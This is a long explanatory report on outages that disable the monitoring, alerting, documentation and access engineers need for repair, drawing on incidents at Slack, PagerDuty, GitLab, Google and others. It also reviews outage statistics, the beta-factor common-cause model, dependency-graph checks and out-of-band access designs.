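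Slack, the workplace chat service, lost its dashboards on January 4, 2021, the first working day of the year for many users. Slack ran on AWS, in several private networks connected by hubs that AWS managed. Traffic rose overnight from its lowest level of the year to one of its highest, and users' apps downloaded more data than usual after the holidays. One hub did not add capacity fast enough and began dropping data.

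Slack's dashboards and alerting service ran in one private network and their databases in another. When the hub connecting the networks became overloaded, engineers lost the dashboards even though the databases were working. Slack said it had tried to keep its monitoring independent of the rest of its infrastructure. An outside monitoring service had given the first warning. Engineers still had logs and command-line tools, and they could query the databases directly, though this was far less efficient than using the dashboards' ready-made queries.

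Without dashboards, several engineers signed in to individual servers to look for the fault. Slack's automation then shut down some of those servers, disconnecting some engineers in the middle of an investigation. The automation adjusted the number of servers partly by how busy their processors were. Processors do little while programs wait for a slow network, so the automation removed servers when Slack needed more.

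The automation soon began adding servers instead, because another measure showed that the existing ones were running out of capacity to accept requests. It tried to add 1,200 between 7:01 and 7:15 am Pacific time. This overwhelmed the program that sets up new servers. It reached its limit on open files and exceeded an AWS quota. Engineers could not start new copies of the dashboard service, because that required the same program. They had the program working again at about 8:15 am, and an hour later Slack was usable but slow.

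The missing dashboards hampered Slack's engineers but affected the network repair less. AWS's own monitoring alerted its engineers to the lost data. They added capacity to the hub by hand, and the network was back to normal by 10:40 am. The dashboards would probably have helped most with the servers, since engineers could have seen sooner that the automation was removing them. Slack decided to put the dashboards in the same private network as their databases. It also planned to test the server setup program regularly under heavy load and to ask AWS for extra hub capacity before the end of the next holiday season.

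### Warnings that did not arrive

A missing alert is easy to overlook because people also receive no alert when nothing is wrong. Something similar happened on November 13, 2026, at Hotel Ling Bao, part of the Phantasialand theme park near Cologne. An automatic dosing system pumped too much chlorine into the hotel's pool. A safety system detected the problem and sent warnings by email, but Microsoft's email service was down because of the defect in its gateway servers.

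Nobody noticed the danger until guests began having trouble breathing (Sharma, *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage*, 2026). About 40 emergency responders went to the hotel. They examined 15 guests and took four to hospitals, where one person with a moderate injury stayed for observation (EconoTimes, *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt*, 2026).

Phantasialand gave the explanation about the emails to the German broadcaster WDR. The news agency dpa-AFX also asked the company about it but had received no answer when BÖRSE ONLINE published the agency's report. Phantasialand has an interest in blaming Microsoft, but its account fits the timing of the email outage.

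Microsoft's outage removed the hotel's warning of the chlorine fault, though it did not cause the fault itself. As a result, staff apparently did not close the pool in time. EconoTimes quotes cybersecurity architect Stephan Skrobisch suggesting that an audible alarm could have alerted them. An alarm seems better than email for a pool even when email works, because a warning about breathing hazards should not wait until somebody reads a message.

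Most technology companies use specialized services to call engineers to an outage, and these services can fail too. PagerDuty, one of the best known, had an outage on August 28, 2025. It started at 3:53 UTC with a failure in Kafka, the system PagerDuty's programs used to pass messages to one another, according to PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages*. Customers in its US service regions received some notifications late. Briefly's *PagerDuty's Kafka Outage Silences Alerts for Thousands of Companies*, a summary of the company's report, adds that PagerDuty rejected about 95% of incoming events during the worst 38 minutes. PagerDuty said no data was lost, which could still be true if customers' systems sent the rejected events again.

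Customers were also slow to find out about the outage. PagerDuty explained that its staff were writing status updates, but the updates did not appear on the public status page until staff added them by hand under a backup procedure. A late status update from an alerting company can delay other companies' repairs, because customers who don't know that alerts aren't arriving will keep waiting for a call instead of asking someone to watch the dashboards.

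PagerDuty restored normal service at 10:10 UTC. A smaller outage began at 16:38 that day, and staff used what they had learned to limit its effects within 50 minutes. The second outage also helped them find the root cause of the first.

Alerts can also get lost between the monitoring system and the alerting service. For almost an hour one April morning, the monitoring company Datadog had trouble delivering alerts to PagerDuty, Slack, Microsoft Teams and several other services, according to its *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie*. A customer who had set up PagerDuty and Slack as backups for each other could have missed alerts on both, because both relied on Datadog to send them.

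Datadog later delivered many of the delayed messages, but not the PagerDuty alerts or Slack notifications, because it judged that nobody could still act on them. This was sensible in most cases, since hours-old alerts can send engineers after problems that have already ended. However, affected customers therefore had to check for themselves what had gone wrong during that hour.

Monitoring on a different cloud is not necessarily safer. Grafana runs its monitoring and on-call services on several clouds. During Google's 2025 outage, Grafana (2025) warned that all its products might be affected, including alerting, even for customers whose services it ran on AWS or Microsoft's Azure. One reason was that Google's outage had also affected Fastly, which delivered some of the files Grafana's web pages needed. People who had already signed in and had those files saved in their browsers could keep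 working.

### Lost instructions, contacts and secrets

GitLab's staff look up their procedures in an online handbook, which went down during the Google outage. Kyrala writes that the staff struggled to remember exactly how to escalate the problem and which details Google would need from them, such as GitLab's organization ID. They could not open a support case in the normal way because Google's administrative website was not working. Some of GitLab's measurements were missing because it stored them on Google Cloud.

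The responders still had Slack and incident.io, a service for managing outages. They opened an incident at 11:06 am Pacific time and noticed that the failing services all depended on Google's storage. At 11:32 am they contacted Google through a shared Slack channel, and Google acknowledged the problem about 20 minutes later. The handbook was back by 11:55 am.

GitLab's difficulties probably did not lengthen its outage much. Google's engineers had started work within two minutes of the first crashes, long before GitLab could have called them. GitLab also couldn't have escaped the outage by moving traffic between its three zones, because all of them were affected equally. The lost instructions would have mattered far more if the fault had affected only GitLab, since Google might not have noticed it without a support case.

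Programs can also lose access to the passwords and keys they need. Roblox stored these secrets in a system called Vault, which depended on Consul. While Consul was failing, Roblox's systems could not retrieve the secrets they used to identify themselves to one another. Roblox does not say that its engineers were also locked out. Companies prepare for engineers being locked out by setting up break-glass accounts for emergency sign-in.

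### Copies in other places

The usual remedy is to put a status page, a second chat system and copies of the most important runbooks somewhere that does not rely on the main service. How separate they need to be depends on how far a fault can spread. AWS's decision to run its status console in several regions would protect the console from another single-region failure like the one in 2017. The same arrangement would not have helped Google in 2025, when a faulty policy reached all its regions within seconds. A status page run by another company would have been safer, as long as it did not also use Google Cloud.

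Staff also need a way to publish updates by hand, as they did at AWS and PagerDuty. An automatic status page can react faster than people, but if it relies on monitoring that has failed, it may keep showing that everything is fine.

A second chat system works only if people know beforehand where to go. During Facebook's 2021 outage, employees scattered to several services. Sharma reports that during Microsoft's 2026 outage, some Japanese government staff switched to paper and text messages, and some Australian schools texted parents asking them to report absences by phone. Text messages can replace email quickly only if the organization has saved the phone numbers somewhere other than its email accounts.

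After the Google outage, GitLab concluded that critical procedures and contact details should be available offline or in more than one place. A local copy on each engineer's laptop is easy to search and needs no network. A printed copy can be used even if the laptops fail, but it is harder to update.

Both kinds of copy go out of date, and long instructions do so quickly. Suppose a runbook has 20 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of changing in any month. After one month, the chance that every step in an old copy is still correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%. After six months, it is about 30%. One wrong step may stop a repair or make the outage worse.

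Restoring even a recent copy can cause problems. Roblox's engineers restored Consul from a copy that was only a few hours old. They expected to lose a little configuration data, but they were right to try it, since they believed they could correct anything missing by hand. When they tried to bring back the caches almost two days later, some of the scheduling information was wrong, probably because of the restoration, which gave them another problem to solve during the recovery.

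Companies can reduce this risk by updating laptop copies automatically and printing only information that rarely changes, such as account numbers, emergency phone numbers and directions for reaching the backup chat. A date on each page would help engineers judge whether to trust it. Detailed repair commands are less suitable for printing because they change more often and engineers would have to type them in by hand, risking an error like the single wrong value that took down S3.

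## How often does this happen, and how much time does it cost?

The main statistical studies of outages don't count how many disabled the tools needed to repair them. Researchers usually classify outages by cause and fix, and losing access to those tools is neither. Under most of these schemes, Facebook's 2021 outage would count as a network or configuration failure, and the hours its engineers spent without access would not appear. A few studies still contain relevant evidence.

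### Dependencies in thirteen AWS outages

*AID* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to counting these outages. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei, examined more than 1,000 incidents at Huawei Cloud in 2019 and thirteen major AWS outages from 2011 to 2020. They report that badly managed dependencies between services were the most common cause of failures at Huawei Cloud, but give no figure. They linked five of the thirteen AWS outages (38%) to dependencies, and found that dependencies slowed recovery in three.

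Those three outages differ from the lockouts at Facebook and OpenAI. Two began with power failures. AWS's database and load-balancing services restarted quickly, but they could not fully recover until the storage service they relied on did. Nothing in the paper suggests that engineers had lost their tools.

The third outage, in November 2020, began in Kinesis, which handles data streams. Its failure also disabled a service that AWS needed to notify customers in the usual way. Kinesis took more than ten hours to recover, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to how Kinesis worked, not to the lost notifications.

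The count also seems to omit an outage that fits the pattern better. In September 2015, AWS's engineers could not add capacity to DynamoDB because its metadata service was too overloaded to handle their requests. AWS published a summary of that outage, so it was presumably among the thirteen, but the researchers did not include it in the five they linked to dependencies. They were looking for dependencies between services, and this one was within a single service.

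The thirteen outages are not a random sample, and even if they were, three out of thirteen would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 8% to 50%. AWS does not disclose in detail how its engineers diagnosed the five outages, so the researchers could not say how much time the dependencies had added.

### Larger samples

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected many more outages but had less information about each. They searched the web for outages at 32 popular services from 2009 to 2015 and found 597. They used 13 labels for causes and eight for fixes, but none for lost tools or access. Only 40% of the descriptions gave a cause and 24% gave a fix, so even with a label for lockouts, they would probably have missed many.

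They did find that backups often failed to prevent an outage because software did not detect the fault, the switch to the backup failed, or the backup broke too. Most of their examples concern automatic recovery. A few involve the people doing the repair, such as on-call staff at Google who prolonged a recovery because they had too little training for a certain kind of power failure.

A company's internal records are more complete. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analyzes all 103 post-incident reports that Google wrote about its networks over two years. One of its 19 categories of cause comes close to lost access. Some of the programs that control Google's networks communicate over a separate out-of-band network, which failed completely in three cases and partially in others. But this category covers programs that could not reach one another, and the paper does not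 report whether engineers were cut off too.

Govindan and colleagues have no separate category for lost monitoring data. They listed one failure under devices running out of resources, because the control plane had failed when it reached a limit on how many tasks it could run at once. Engineers took a long time to find that cause because both sets of programs that collected monitoring data were inside the cluster that had failed. They mention that monitoring data was inaccessible for the same reason in "a few" of the 103 failures, which would be a few percent.

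This rough figure may be the best available for lost monitoring data. Google wrote the reports for its own engineers and had a policy of not blaming anyone, so it had less reason to leave out embarrassing details. But it wrote a report only the first time each failure occurred, so the figure does not show how often engineers lost monitoring data.

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022; summarized in slides by Satarin, 2023) covers 152 serious incidents at Microsoft Teams. A complex cause delayed the repair in 7.2% of them. More often, in 30%, engineers knew the cause but lost time to poor documentation and procedures, slow deployment or manual work.

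*Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues), Microsoft's own summary, describes the 30% as a share of the delay. The slides are more likely to be right, because their three categories add up to 30% of incidents. The study therefore shows how often such delays occurred but not how long they lasted.

The Teams study has no category for lost access either. Its "deployment delay" category could include both incidents where engineers could not reach the deployment system and incidents where they had to wait for a slow deployment. For another 28% of the incidents, the researchers could not tell what, if anything, had delayed the repair.

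Newer work mostly uses the same categories. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can identify an incident's cause and suggest a fix from a written description, which leaves out whatever kept engineers from applying the fix. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) is more relevant because it treats tooling support as one of six influences on how well engineers handle an incident, but a tool that nobody built is a different problem from one that failed along with the service.

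Adding a category for lost access would not be enough unless everyone used it the same way. *AutoARTS*, by Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, found that even within Microsoft's Azure, teams chose cause labels from different lists, which were often ambiguous or incomplete.

### The Uptime Institute's figures

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, bases its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) on two surveys and a collection of public reports. In the 2025 survey of more than 800 operators, half said they had had an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. Fifty-seven percent put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put it above $1 million.

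The leading cause depends on the source. Power problems caused 45% of the most recent serious outages at operators' data centers. In an early 2026 survey about IT services in general, network problems were the most common cause. In the public reports from 2025, it was damage to fiber and other cables outside data centers. None of the three sources has a category for lost tools or access.

Uptime collected 122 public reports of outages in 2025. The outage ended within 12 hours in 55% of them, but the share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the increase partly to cable damage, which somebody has to repair physically, and also mention cyberattacks. The longer outages are therefore not evidence that lockouts have become more common.

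Uptime rates the accuracy of public reports as poor and that of its surveys as fair to good. The respondents are anonymous, and their answers can vary with their jobs. Some results are based on few replies, including the 45% for power, which comes from 96 people. That question also asked for a single primary cause, so if a power failure shut down a data center and locked the staff out, an operator would presumably answer "power".

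### Which outages become public

Public reports greatly overrepresent long outages, because companies and newspapers seldom publish anything about a failure that lasted half an hour. About 80% of the failures in Google's internal reports lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, whereas about 45% of Uptime's public outages lasted more than 12 hours. The two collections aren't fully comparable, because Google's covers only networks and its durations end when engineers have fixed the fault, even if services take longer to return.

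Public reports probably make lockouts look more common than they are, because a lockout prolongs an outage and so makes it more newsworthy. If 2% of all outages involved a lockout, and these were ten times as likely as the others to be reported publicly, about 17% of reported outages would involve a lockout.

Companies' reluctance to disclose failures has the opposite effect. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2019* (2019) criticized cloud providers for usually offering little or no commentary on their failures and sometimes not admitting to them at all. A company has particular reason to keep quiet about a lockout because it can reveal both a design mistake and a security weakness. Facebook's own account, for example, did not explain why its out-of-band access had failed.

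Comparisons between companies are also distorted because some report their outages more openly than others. One social media service in the survey by Gunawi and colleagues averaged 23 outages a year, far more than any other, mostly because the company announced them itself. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that there is no standard evaluation of reliability for cloud services, while public agencies in the United States provide one for cars.

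Internal studies also have gaps. The Teams researchers left out about 35% of the incidents they considered because the post-incident reports were incomplete. If engineers are less likely to finish a report after a confused response, the omitted incidents could be the ones in which they had the most trouble with their tools.

### Time to diagnose and time to regain access

Measuring how much time a lockout adds requires knowing how long the same outage would have lasted with working tools. Researchers almost never know this, and a long repair by itself is weak evidence that a lockout caused the delay. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that the least serious incidents took the longest to resolve, because engineers often left them for later. Most failures at Google that lasted more than 100 minutes were also minor.

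In the study of generative AI services, engineers resolved incidents faster with a troubleshooting guide than without one. The difference is not a reliable estimate of the time lost when a runbook is unavailable, because people probably write guides mainly for familiar problems, such as expired keys, which are easier to fix anyway.

An outage's timeline is more informative if it shows both when engineers knew the cause and when they could act on it. In OpenAI's December 2024 outage, engineers found the cause in three minutes, about 1% of the time until full recovery. Reverting a change is normally quick, so the lockout probably accounts for most of the 80 minutes before the first cluster recovered and most of the four hours before the last one did.

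The 2022 Rogers outage looks like the reverse. Diagnosis took about 14 hours, and the first large group of customers had service again only two hours later. But some of those 14 hours were spent regaining access to the failed routers' logs, and the published report does not show how many.

These two outages show why we can't use average "time to diagnose" and "time to repair" to work out how much time engineers lose when an outage disables their tools. The delay counts as repair time if they already understand the fault, but as diagnosis time if they need access to find it, which makes the fault look harder to understand than it was. Companies could measure the delay separately by recording when engineers regained access, as well as when they identified the cause and made the repair.

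### How far a frequency can be stated

Nobody can give a defensible figure for the share of outages that disable the tools needed to repair them, because the studies don't record it and there is no complete list of outages from which to calculate it.

Dependencies slowed recovery in three of thirteen major AWS outages (23%), though a stricter definition would remove some of these and add others. On Google's networks about a decade ago, engineers lost monitoring data in a few percent of the new kinds of failure. These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

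Lockouts probably make up well under 23% of all outages, because that AWS figure comes from major outages and includes cases in which engineers apparently kept their tools. Lockouts clearly recur among the longest outages at large companies, since Facebook, OpenAI, Rogers and CenturyLink all had one within six years. A lockout can take up a few minutes if engineers have another way in, or most of the outage if somebody has to travel to the machines.

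## Why do backup paths that look independent fail together?

A second way into a failed system can limit a lockout to a few minutes if it still works when the usual one fails. Facebook had out-of-band access during its 2021 outage and Optus had alternate connections during its 2023 outage, but neither helped much. These backups would have been good protection if the main and backup paths had failed independently, meaning that the failure of one did not make the failure of the other more likely.

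### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a company has two paths to its equipment, and each is down on a given day with probability q. If the failures are independent, both are down with probability q × q. But suppose a fraction β (beta) of each path's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability that both are down is then about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here βq is the chance of a shared failure, and the squared part is the chance that two unrelated failures happen to coincide. If each path is down on 1% of days (q = 0.01), the results are:

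| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both of two paths are down | Chance that all of three paths are down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both paths, a double failure is about 11 times as likely as it would be with independent paths. The company would lose both paths about once every two and a half years instead of once every 27.

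With β = 0.1, a third path barely reduces the chance of a total loss, because the shared cause disables that path too. If failures were independent, it would make a total loss a hundred times less likely. The company would gain far more by keeping two paths and reducing β to 0.01 than by adding a third.

This formula is called the beta-factor model. Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974) developed it for nuclear safety, where engineers install several pumps or generators in case one fails. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), it was the first model analysts used for common-cause failures in risk studies.

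The model assumes that a common cause always disables every component in the group. According to the commission's procedures, this assumption is reasonably accurate, though slightly pessimistic, for groups of up to about four components. It is too pessimistic for larger groups, and newer models add parameters for causes that disable only some of the components.

American nuclear plants have long records of such failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates that about 2% of failure events in a pair of components disable both, down from 4% in older data. β is higher than 2% because it is a share of one component's failures rather than of all events. In 100 events, 98 disable one component and two disable both, so each component fails about 51 times, and two of those failures are shared. That makes β about 4%. If q is 0.01, a double failure is then five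 times as likely as it would be with independent components.

A technology company can't apply this figure directly, because nuclear analysts define common-cause failures narrowly. They use β for shared causes that their model of the plant doesn't explicitly include, as IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) also explains. If two pumps stop because they need the same power supply, the analysts put the power supply in the model. They would also model the DNS servers that Facebook's out-of-band access needed, so failures caused by losing those servers would not count toward the 4%.

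Computer systems may also share more causes of failure than pumps do. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) quotes a Google estimate that close to 37% of failures in its global storage system were truly correlated. This suggests that independence is a poor starting assumption, although the figure isn't β for any particular pair of machines.

Software is especially prone to shared failures. Two copies of a program with the same bug can fail at the same moment if they receive the same input, whereas two pumps of the same model usually wear out at different times. Optus's routers all disconnected under the same rule, and repair tools that rely on one AI model could share its mistakes. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the beta-factor model to software in digital control systems. The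 method involves looking for a shared cause of failure and for the coupling that lets it reach all the components.

### The chance that matters during an outage

A recovery path is useful only when the service is down, so the right number for planning is c, the chance that the recovery path is down given that the service has an outage, rather than the path's overall failure rate. In the example with β = 0.1, each path is down on 1% of days, but when one is down, the other is also down about 11% of the time (0.0011 / 0.01).

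Suppose a repair takes one hour with the recovery path and eight hours without it. The expected repair time in hours is

(1 − c) × 1 + c × 8 = 1 + 7c

If c is 0.001, the average repair takes barely more than an hour. If c is 0.5, it takes four and a half hours.

Records from ordinary days are a poor guide to c, the chance that the recovery path is down during an outage. Suppose a company has outages on four days out of 1,000. Its recovery path works on 995 of the other 996 days, or 99.9% of them, but is down on three of the four outage days, so c is 0.75. Someone who planned with the ordinary failure rate would expect repairs to take about an hour, but they would average six and a quarter hours.

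To shorten those repairs, the company would have to find out what the backup path shares with the service. Making the path more reliable on ordinary days would not shorten them.

An average c can also mislead, because c differs between kinds of outage. Suppose a recovery path works in nine small outages and fails in one large one. The average c is 0.1 and the average repair takes 1.7 hours, but the large outage lasts eight hours and probably affects the most people. Facebook's "storm" drills, for example, could not show what c was for the loss of the whole backbone.

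### Drawing the dependencies

When c is high, a dependency graph, which shows each part of a system and what it needs, can often show why. Ford (2012), in *Icebergs in the Clouds*, suggested drawing one for cloud services with two kinds of link. "Needs all of" links connect a part to things it can't work without, such as a server's power and network. "Needs any of" links connect it to alternatives, such as two power supplies when either one is enough.

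Engineers can then use the graph to check whether the system could recover from a cold start, when nothing is running:

1. Mark every part that can start alone.
2. Mark every other part whose needs the marked parts now meet.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. Look at the parts that are still unmarked, because they can never start.

An unmarked part is in a loop, depends on one, or needs something that is missing from the graph. The check is quick even for a large system, because every round except the last marks at least one more part.

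In an invented system with six parts, engineers use a deployment tool to install the address records that DNS needs. They can open the tool through either the normal sign-in service or an emergency console.

| Part | Needs | Starts in the original design | Starts with a printed address list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Nothing | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Network | Power | Round 2 | Round 2 |
| DNS | Network and deployment tool | Never | Round 5 |
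| Sign-in service | Network and DNS | Never | Round 6 |
| Emergency console | Network and DNS | Never | Round 3 |
| Deployment tool | Network, and either the sign-in service or the emergency console | Never | Round 4 |

Engineers can reach the deployment tool through the normal sign-in service or the emergency console, but both routes need DNS, and DNS needs the deployment tool. After a complete shutdown, the power and the network start, but nothing else can. A test that disabled only one route would miss this problem, because engineers could still use the other.

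The loop breaks if one tool in it can use something outside the system instead. If the engineers print the addresses of the important machines, the emergency console needs the network and either DNS or the printed list. It can then start in round 3, followed by the deployment tool, DNS and the sign-in service, in that order. A second emergency console of the same design would not help, because it would need DNS too.

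The same procedure works for smaller outages. Engineers mark the parts that would survive, then check whether the others could come back. If DNS fails in the original design, only the power and the network survive, so the engineers are as stuck as after a complete shutdown.

### Why people miss the loops

In the invented system, the DNS team knows it needs the deployment tool, the deployment team knows it needs a way to sign in, and the sign-in team knows it needs DNS. Each team can describe its own needs correctly without anybody noticing the loop. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of division in real clouds, where separate teams usually run different services and see only their own and those closely related to them.

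Suppliers make the problem worse by keeping their own dependencies secret. Ford imagines an application that stores copies of its data with two cloud companies. Each company has several sites with separate network connections, but both buy their connections from the same provider. If that provider fails, the application loses access to both copies at once. The customer could not have known about the shared provider, because the contracts are confidential.

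Ford called the paper speculative, but similar cases have happened. Washington State's 911 service lost all four of Comtech's circuits in 2018 because they ran over the same CenturyLink network. Zhai describes a storm in Dublin that disabled a local power source and its backup generator, taking down Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region for many hours. A customer who had rented from both companies for safety could have lost both services.

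Ford also expected companies to repackage and resell one another's cloud services, much as banks package loans into complicated financial products. Each layer of resale would put another confidential contract between customers and the equipment they rely on. Even an honest supplier may then not know what its own service depends on.

Loops also appear because engineers build their tools on the platform that the tools are supposed to repair. This is reasonable because the platform already has security updates, backups and staff who know how to run it, and a separate platform for repair tools would cost money. Sharing the platform may even make the tools more reliable on an ordinary day, although it raises c.

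Two of the strange loops that SNAFUcatchers describe arose this way. In one, an automated process began installing an incompatible version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, on several hundred machines. Some of the monitoring tools also needed Apache, so the engineers lost them during the repair. The site kept running partly because a few machines had been poorly maintained and their update process was broken, so they kept the old version.

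The other case involved Travis CI, a service that hundreds of teams at one company used to build and test software. When its message server failed, the engineers decided to move to a new one. They normally made such changes through Travis CI itself, which was down, but they had already chosen another way to make changes in an emergency, and it worked.

Participants in the workshop used the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that arise from unexpected interactions between distant parts of a system. SNAFUcatchers argue that dark debt has no specific countermeasure because it is invisible until something goes wrong. They add that companies that suffered such failures had already used careful design, code review and testing.

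This seems too pessimistic for loops like the one through DNS, which anyone with a complete graph could find. It is more convincing for faults that appear only under unusual conditions, such as the bug that let Google's maintenance software stop several clusters at once in 2019. In practice, though, companies often learn about their dependencies from outages. According to Yang and colleagues, AWS made its load-balancing service less dependent on its storage service only after an outage in 2014, and made two services less dependent on Kinesis after the outage of 2020.

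### Auditing for hidden dependencies

Ford suggested that cloud companies might show their dependencies to a trusted auditor, even if they refused to publish them. Ford's model for this was Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety. The auditor could combine the companies' dependency graphs, add failure rates and estimate how reliable a service really was.

Two years later, Zhai, Chen, Ford and colleagues (2014) presented a system for such audits in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*. The system collects data about networks, hardware and software to look for "risk groups", which are sets of components that would cause an outage if they all failed together.

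In an example from Zhai's thesis, a service keeps copies of its data on three servers in separate racks. The company expects the service to stop only if all three servers fail. But if the racks share one network switch, that switch is a risk group by itself, because its failure alone would stop the service. DNS is also a risk group by itself in the invented six-part system, although the company might have thought that engineers would lose access only if both the sign-in service and the emergency console failed.

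The researchers tested a prototype on a model of a cloud with 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches and routers. The prototype found about 90% of the relevant dependencies within three hours. People would take much longer, but the dependencies it missed could include one that causes a future lockout.

The system can also compare rival companies without making them reveal their designs. Each company lists its components, and an encrypted calculation shows how many components the lists have in common but not which ones. A customer could use the results to choose the two suppliers with the least overlap. But the calculation doesn't account for how the components fit together, so it can't distinguish a shared part with many alternatives from one whose failure would take down both suppliers. It also depends on the companies providing complete and honest lists.

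*Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) argues that an audit before launch misses the risks that later updates introduce, and proposes a new audit at every important change. This would help with dependencies that build up gradually. Some companies also use tools that look for dependency loops in running systems.

### What the estimates and graphs leave out

Even the nuclear industry finds β hard to estimate, because shared failures are rare. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 complete common-cause failures at American plants from 1997 to 2001, but only two from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves little data for estimating β. With only two events in a period, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the observed rate to more than three times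 the observed rate.

Combining data from different equipment gives analysts more events but can hide real differences. In its 1989 procedures, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that β did not seem to vary much between very different types of component. Ma and colleagues found large differences in the related measures that analysts now use. Estimates for pumps and generators were about 40% to 70% lower than the general starting estimates, while estimates for strainers, which filter water, were two to three times higher.

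*Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, examines whether NASA could use nuclear figures for spacecraft. It notes that the records depend on somebody's judgment about whether failures that occurred close together had the same cause, and that plants differ in their designs, maintenance and testing. A technology company that borrowed a β from another industry would face the same problems.

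A company will rarely have had enough outages to estimate c from its own records. If c were 10%, a recovery path would still have about a 4% chance of working in 30 outages in a row, so 30 successes are only fairly good evidence that c is below 10%. Similar evidence that c is below 1% would require about 300 successes, and the system would almost certainly change during that time. For most companies, looking for shared causes is therefore more useful than trying to calculate c precisely.

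A simple dependency graph shows whether one part needs another, but not how much capacity it needs. In 2021, a graph could have shown that AWS's monitoring used the internal network, but not that a surge of connections would overload the devices leading to it. The cold-start procedure has the same weakness, because it assumes that starting one part never prevents another from starting. At Microsoft in 2026, the servers that recovered received so much waiting traffic that they froze again.

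Yang and colleagues also consider it too crude to record only whether one service depends on another. At Huawei Cloud, they observed a service that called two others, and one affected it much more than the other. They developed a way to estimate the strength of each dependency from records of calls between services. This can help engineers decide what to check first during an outage. It is less likely to help with a recovery path that nobody uses on ordinary days, since there would be few calls to measure.

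Most graphs also leave out people. Nuclear analysts look for components that share a maintenance crew or operating instructions, because one mistake could disable all of them. In an example from the commission's procedures, workers service three pumps a month apart and test each one a month after servicing it. If they make a mistake on the first pump, they will probably discover it during the test, before they repeat it on the third. Under the procedures, analysts also treat repeated mistakes as less likely when different people work on each component.

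A technology company's two recovery paths can fail together even if they use separate cables, suppliers and software. If only one engineer knows how to operate them, neither works when that engineer is asleep or unreachable. If Rogers had drawn a dependency graph that included its staff and their phone companies, it could have seen before the 2022 outage that many employees would be hard to reach if its network failed.

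## How can a recovery path be built to survive the failure it is for?

Engineers who design a recovery path know that something will fail, but not what. They can give the path its own equipment, so that it works whatever happens to the service. They can also build the service to run longer without repair, or to require less to repair. Large companies usually combine these approaches, because each one has gaps.

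### Out-of-band access

The usual equipment for out-of-band access is a console server, a small computer wired to the maintenance ports of nearby routers and servers. An engineer can sign in to it and type commands to those machines as if standing next to them, even if they have lost their network settings. The engineer reaches the console server over a separate line, such as a mobile connection or an internet connection from a different provider.

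With this arrangement, repair no longer depends directly on the broken network or competes for its capacity. But engineers also need the console server's address, a way to sign in, and power at the console server. Keeping a list of addresses on each engineer's laptop and a few accounts on the console server would avoid the dependence on DNS that caused Facebook's out-of-band access to fail in 2021. A telephone company also has to get the line from a competitor, as Rogers did after its 2022 outage.

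Some operators build a second network for management. *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity* (Eckert and Behringer, 2018) explains that engineers with such a network can change anything on the main one without cutting themselves off. Without it, they have to set up new equipment working outward from the operations center, because they can reach each device only through the ones before it. But Eckert and Behringer consider a second network too expensive for many smaller providers and most other companies.

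One proposed recovery path is a virtual network, which is cheaper than a separate physical one. It uses the same cables and routers as the main network but has its own addresses, routing and encryption. The devices build it automatically, and engineers' ordinary configuration changes can't disrupt it. A mistaken routing change could therefore stop customers' traffic without stopping the repair.

Eckert and Behringer acknowledge that this approach can never be as separate as a second physical network. It probably would not have helped at Rogers, where the shared routers ran out of memory. They also recommend listing the devices' addresses in DNS, because the addresses don't show where a device is. This is convenient, but engineers would need their own copy of the list because DNS may be unreachable during an outage, as it was at Facebook.

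Even a completely separate line ends at the same site as the equipment it serves. On July 15, 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop disrupted a data center in the Netherlands that hosts part of Google's europe-west4 region. According to Google Cloud (2026), a backup power system failed to take over and one row of equipment lost power. The main cooling system also stopped, and the spare was out of use because of construction work. The hall reached 44°C, and by 7:55 pm Pacific time engineers had shut down all the servers and network devices they could still reach.

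The temperature was back to normal at 9:05 pm, and the data center's operator told Google 19 minutes later. Google's engineers began restoring the network at 9:56 pm with the devices they could reach. A technician arrived at 10:40 pm to recover the console servers, which were working again by 11:10 pm. The network was fully back at 12:33 am, and the last customers of Google Cloud VMware Engine, one of the affected services, had their systems back at 2:36 am.

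Google Cloud doesn't explain why the console servers were down. They may have lost power or overheated, or engineers may have shut them down with everything else. If they had worked from 9:56 pm, the engineers would have saved at most 74 minutes of an outage that lasted almost nine and a half hours. Google didn't mention the console servers in the improvements it listed afterward.

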